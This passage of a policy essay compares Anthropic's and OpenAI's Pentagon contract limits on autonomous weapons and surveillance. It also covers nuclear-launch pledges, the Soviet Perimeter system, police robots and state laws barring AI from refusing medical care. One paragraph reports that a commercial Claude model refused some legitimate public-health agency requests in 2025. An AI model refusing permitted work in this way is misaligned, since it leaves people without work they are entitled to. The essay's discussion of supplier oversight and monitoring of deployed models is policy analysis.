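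This reply is convincing as long as the Pentagon has alternatives, and Hegseth said it had many. It would be weaker if one company's model were far better than the rest, or if every supplier insisted on the same exclusions, because the suppliers would then be setting military policy together. But the democratic argument justifies only refusing to buy from Anthropic, and Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The argument does not justify punishing Anthropic's other customers as well.

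"The law" is also less settled than the argument implies. Many of the relevant limits are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself. Arms Control Today reports that it is uncertain whether the Senate committee's proposed rules for autonomous weapons will become law. If they did, Anthropic's complaint about missing law would be somewhat weaker, at least for weapons.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic terms compared

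OpenAI published part of its Pentagon agreement on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The agreement also cites Directive 3000.09, dated January 2023, as requiring rigorous testing. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

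| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Permitted uses, with two exclusions | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | Excluded | Excluded where law or policy requires human control |
| If the Pentagon loosens its policy | No change | The limit may loosen too |
| If Congress passes a stricter law | Both the law and the exclusion apply | The law applies |
| Who can relax the limit | Anthropic, or both parties in a new contract | Possibly the Pentagon alone, by changing its policy |

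OpenAI disputes the third row. It says the agreement refers to laws and policies as they stood when the company signed, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The date attached to the directive supports that reading of the testing terms. But the published wording on human control has no date, and "requires" could naturally mean whatever policy requires at the time of use. A court might have to decide which reading applies.

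Even if the agreement freezes the 2023 policy, it forbids little, because that policy never required a person to approve each target. A radar drone that ran on OpenAI's software and passed both senior reviews would probably comply with the agreement. The same drone running on Claude would breach Anthropic's terms, however well it had performed in tests. OpenAI's published clause reads more like regulated permission, although the company has described its position as a red line against directing autonomous weapons.

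Under OpenAI's approach, commanders only need to follow rules they already know, and the limit becomes stricter automatically if the law does. The approach also kept OpenAI in a position to argue for safeguards from inside the programme. But it adds almost no protection against a government that changes its own rules, which is when a separate limit would be most useful.

A limit written into a contract lasts only as long as the contract is in force and the company is willing to keep the limit. Anthropic relaxed most of its other restrictions during the negotiations, and Google and OpenAI had dropped broader bans under much less pressure. Employees can make it harder for a company to drop its limits, as they did at Google in 2018. In March 2026, staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers compete with it.

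### What a supplier can enforce on a classified network

Anthropic could not have stopped the Pentagon from breaking Anthropic's rules. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that these restrictions were purely contractual. Once Anthropic delivers a model, it cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The government version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score, but the scores don't reach Anthropic and the software can't block anything. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that the company stressed this lack of control to the appeals court.

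If an officer used Claude to choose targets for a drone swarm and nobody approved the attacks, Anthropic would learn of it only from a leak, a contractor or the Pentagon. It could then sue or withhold its next model, but much of the evidence would be secret. Even asking how the military used Claude was risky. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael cited the enquiry as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

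A supplier has more influence before delivery, because it can train a model to refuse certain tasks. This works best when the forbidden task is obvious from the request. A request to compare vehicles in a set of images may not show whether an officer will check the answer or a drone will act on it. Refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, so it could reject one that refused too often.

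The D.C. Circuit treated this influence over training as part of the security risk. The majority did not rely on a kill switch, and it accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". But the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and the Pentagon can't use an old version indefinitely. By that reasoning, almost any AI supplier could pose a similar risk, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same designation.

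OpenAI says it can enforce more because it runs its models for the Pentagon only in the cloud, keeps control of its own safety software and has engineers with security clearances working on the project. Keeping the models off drones is an obstacle to some autonomous weapons, because a drone can't reach a data centre when its link is jammed. It is less of an obstacle when the link works, since a model in the cloud could select targets and send them to weapons elsewhere. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the reported safety layer "safety theater". He was criticising a rival that had just won the work his company had lost, and outsiders can't test either claim because the system is classified.

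OpenAI's limits also depend on the Pentagon's good faith unless the company's engineers can see misuse and block it, which would give them some of the operational power that Hegseth refused to give Anthropic. A contract could instead assign the checking to a government office independent of the programme, such as the Pentagon's inspector general. That office could read the classified logs and report breaches to Congress, without any company having to approve an operation.

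## Nuclear launch, policing and medical decisions

Governments have also faced the choice between a ban and regulated permission in other settings where a machine's decision could kill. Of these, they have come closest to a ban on nuclear launch by AI, although no treaty prohibits it.

### Pledges on nuclear launch

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that people would control all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain's defence AI strategy made a similar promise that year.

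China made a narrower pledge in November 2024, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Peru. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that both men affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before. But he also said that neither was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), so the pledge did not require either country to change its plans.

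Congress put a version into law the following month, as section 1638 of the annual defence act. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes the text, under which AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The section states policy and creates no offence. Arms Control Today reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's 2026 draft would go further and categorically prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The same draft would allow autonomous conventional weapons on conditions, so it combines an absolute ban with regulated permission. Congress had not yet passed the bill in early December.

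In September 2026, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, two Democrats who had sought since 2023 to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, asked President Trump to get Xi to commit to human control of nuclear launch (The Hitavada, *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader agreement, telling CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), the agreement is known mainly from Bessent's remarks, and neither government has explained how it will work.

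| Commitment | What people must control | Form |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on use | Joint political statement |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Written summary of a meeting |
| US defence act, 2024 | Carrying out the president's decision | Statement of policy in a statute |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate | Binding ban, if Congress passes it |
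| Trump and Xi, 2026 | "Major military actions" | Bessent's spoken account |

The last of these covers the most kinds of attack but is the vaguest. A nuclear launch is a major military action, but a single drone strike probably isn't, and a swarm of 1,000 drones might be. Either government could decide for itself which actions count as "major".

### Why rivals accept this line

The pledges are unusual because other nuclear agreements are failing. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and a review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed document. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, still describes AI in nuclear forces as a promising subject for cooperation. It says that governments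 have found it fairly easy to disavow an AI that launches weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing one.

A government with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines gives up very little by leaving the launch decision to humans. A surprise attack can't destroy all its weapons, so the government can wait for reliable information and still retaliate. Leaders also have a personal reason to keep the decision, because it is the greatest power they hold. A drone commander can lose much more by keeping a human in control, because jamming can make a piloted drone useless.

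A ban on AI making nuclear launch decisions is less likely to hold in countries whose weapons might not survive a first attack. Michael Horowitz said in an interview with the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026) that these countries are most at risk from conflict at machine speed. North Korea is a likely example. Its 2022 nuclear law provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system, but doesn't specify whether a person or a machine would carry out the strike.

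AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will never get the launch decision, however laws and technology change, because using nuclear weapons is always a political choice. This describes well how leaders behave when they expect to be alive and in contact with their forces. During the Cold War, however, both superpowers planned for the possibility that their leaders would be killed or cut off from their forces, and arranged for someone else to decide.

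### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's answer was Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 and which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". David Hoffman's 2009 book of that name describes roughly how it worked:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the military high command.
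4. If it detected explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. If the officers acted, special rockets flew across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, with no officers in the bunker, but rejected it. A Russian commander confirmed in 2011 that the system was still in service.

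The system may have made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who trusted it could wait out an uncertain warning, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true. But it also shows that the phrase "human control over the decision" can be read in different ways. The version with officers in a bunker would satisfy the phrase on most readings. A defender of the fully automatic version could argue that it did too, since the leader who switched it on had made a decision, much as a commander does by launching the radar-hunting drone. The Senate committee's wording seems to exclude the automatic version more clearly, because it forbids using the technology for the decision to initiate a launch.

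### Authority that presidents took back

The United States delegated some authority to use nuclear weapons to human commanders. In 1956 President Eisenhower allowed their use in air defence without further approval from him, and in 1957 he approved a wider authorisation for cases where an attack cut communications or left no time to consult him. By the end of 1959, senior commanders had detailed instructions for using this authority, which was later narrowed.

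In January 1961 President Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate who couldn't reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place, but in 1962 he ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. In 1968 President Johnson learned that the standing plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if he died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. He approved changes that allowed a limited response and ruled out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack. Later records are still largely secret, so it isn't clear when the last advance authority ended.

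No court or treaty forced American presidents to restrict who else could launch nuclear weapons. Each restriction returned power to the president who imposed it, whereas a defence secretary who tightens the rules on drones mostly gives up options. Locks on the weapons also physically enforced what had been a written instruction, although American missile submarines had nothing comparable until the 1990s. Better communications weakened the original reason for delegating. If armies could keep reliable links to their drones despite jamming, the case for letting drones select targets would weaken too.

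### Early warning and advice

A ban on AI launching nuclear weapons doesn't cover the information that persuades a leader to launch. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. He had no authority to launch. The Biden–Xi wording would arguably allow software to replace him, as long as a leader made the final decision. The 2022 statement by the United States, Britain and France would not allow this if "informing" has its ordinary meaning.

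Section 1638 does not ban this use. Encode, an advocacy group that helped write the provision, explains in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final authorisation. The Senate draft also omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons.

There are sensible reasons not to ban AI from early warning. In a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list greater confidence in warnings as one benefit of new technology, and new pathways to nuclear use as one risk. Software that correctly identified the 1983 signals as sunlight on clouds would have been valuable. But Horowitz points out that developers have to rely on simulations because nobody has real data on nuclear attacks.

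Even a very good warning system for nuclear attack would produce mostly false alarms. To use invented figures, if a real attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and the system always detects one but also gives a false alarm once a century, about 99% of its alarms would be false. A leader with ten minutes to decide, and perhaps some automation bias, might not take this into account.

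An AI system outside a nuclear command network could also cause a false alarm. Experts in a US-China dialogue warned in September 2026 that an AI system interfering with such a network could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Their proposals include red lines around nuclear systems, human control of major cyberattacks and a hotline, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*. Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. A hotline would probably help more in such a crisis than a pledge that humans will make launch decisions, because the danger is that a person will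 decide based on bad information.

### Police robots

On 7 July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas. After hours of negotiation failed, police put about a pound of explosive on a bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to him and set off the charge. This is thought to be the first time American police used a robot to kill someone. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers involved.

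San Francisco debated in advance whether police could use robots to kill, because a 2021 California law requires local approval of the military equipment that police use. Supervisor Aaron Peskin proposed a flat ban on police using robots as force against anyone. The police department replaced it with a conditional permission, which the Board of Supervisors approved by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November 2022. Police could use a robot to kill if lives were in imminent danger and no other option would work, and only a few senior officers could authorise it. After protests, the board temporarily banned lethal use on 6 December while a committee reconsidered the policy.

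All these machines were remotely controlled. An officer chose the target in Dallas and would have done so in San Francisco, so a ban on autonomous weapons would have affected neither case. The San Francisco ban is much broader because it forbids killing with a robot even when a person controls it. A similar ban in Dallas would have ruled out the operation there, which may well have saved officers' lives.

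The permission was easy to withdraw because nobody depended on it yet. The city's police had never used a robot this way, had no armed robots in service and could still call on marksmen. An army that had equipped whole units with lethal robots would have been much harder to overrule within a week.

Congress does not appear to have passed any law on armed police robots since 2025, and the closest state laws mostly concern drones. North Dakota has barred police from putting lethal weapons on drones since 2015, but its law did not ban less lethal ones such as tear gas. Massachusetts legislators have considered a broader bill on weapons mounted on robots, first filed in 2023.

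### Denial of medical care

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. Patients can appeal a refusal, but someone who is seriously ill may die or get much worse in the meantime.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids AI to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified clinician may make that decision, after considering the patient's own records and circumstances. Several states passed related laws in 2025:

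| State | Main rule |
|---|---|
| California | AI may not deny, delay or modify care; a clinician decides |
| Texas | Automated systems may not make a refusal, even in part |
| Nebraska | AI may not be the sole basis for a refusal |
| Arizona | A medical director must review each refusal and use independent judgment |

These laws forbid less than they seem to. An insurer in California may still use AI to summarise records, sort and approve requests, and pick out the ones a clinician should question. The state also can't regulate many employers' health plans, because federal law covers them.

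The main weakness of requiring human approval is that people can approve decisions without reviewing them. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after software flagged them in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine tests and that the refusals came after patients had received care. A rule that only required a doctor's signature would have allowed this, while California's requirement to consider each patient's circumstances should prohibit it. A regulator would have to check the time records to detect a violation.

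Drafters of weapons rules could copy one feature of these laws, which is that they mainly restrict refusals. Software may approve care by itself but may not refuse it, because a wrongful refusal can kill a patient, while a wrongful approval costs the insurer money. An equivalent weapons rule would let software call off an attack without human approval but never start one. An army could accept the first part of that rule without giving up much, since it would only let a drone break off an attack by itself, for example when it detects a child.

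### When a bright line is acceptable

| Decision | How often it arises | Time available | Is there a clear act to forbid? | What a ban gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch by AI | Almost never | Minutes, or longer with safe submarines | Yes, the launch order | Very little |
| Killing with a police robot | Very rarely | Often hours | Yes, arming the robot | Little, outside rare sieges |
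| Refusal of care by AI | Millions of times a year | Usually days | Yes, issuing the refusal | Staff time |
| Attack on soldiers by an autonomous drone | Potentially many times a day | Seconds to minutes | Partly, since networks share the work | A lot under jamming |

The last column probably matters most, as it did for gas and submarines. Insurers refuse care often, but states still banned AI from making that decision because the ban requires only clinicians' time. The high volume of decisions makes the ban easier to evade, since an insurer has a financial reason to shorten each review. A nuclear decision almost never arises, so a president could give it full attention.

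A rule that a person must decide is harder to apply to weapons than to policing because there can be much less time. The rule is workable for a police siege that lasts all evening, but not for a ship with seconds to stop a missile. The forbidden act also has to be easy to recognise. A nuclear launch order is a single, deliberate step that requires codes, while several sensors and programs may together select a drone's target.

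A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would be easier to adopt for police than for armies, because police seldom face jamming and usually have other ways to stop a suspect. Governments would lose least by forbidding these weapons in policing. The ICRC worries about their use by security forces, but a CCW protocol would not cover policing.
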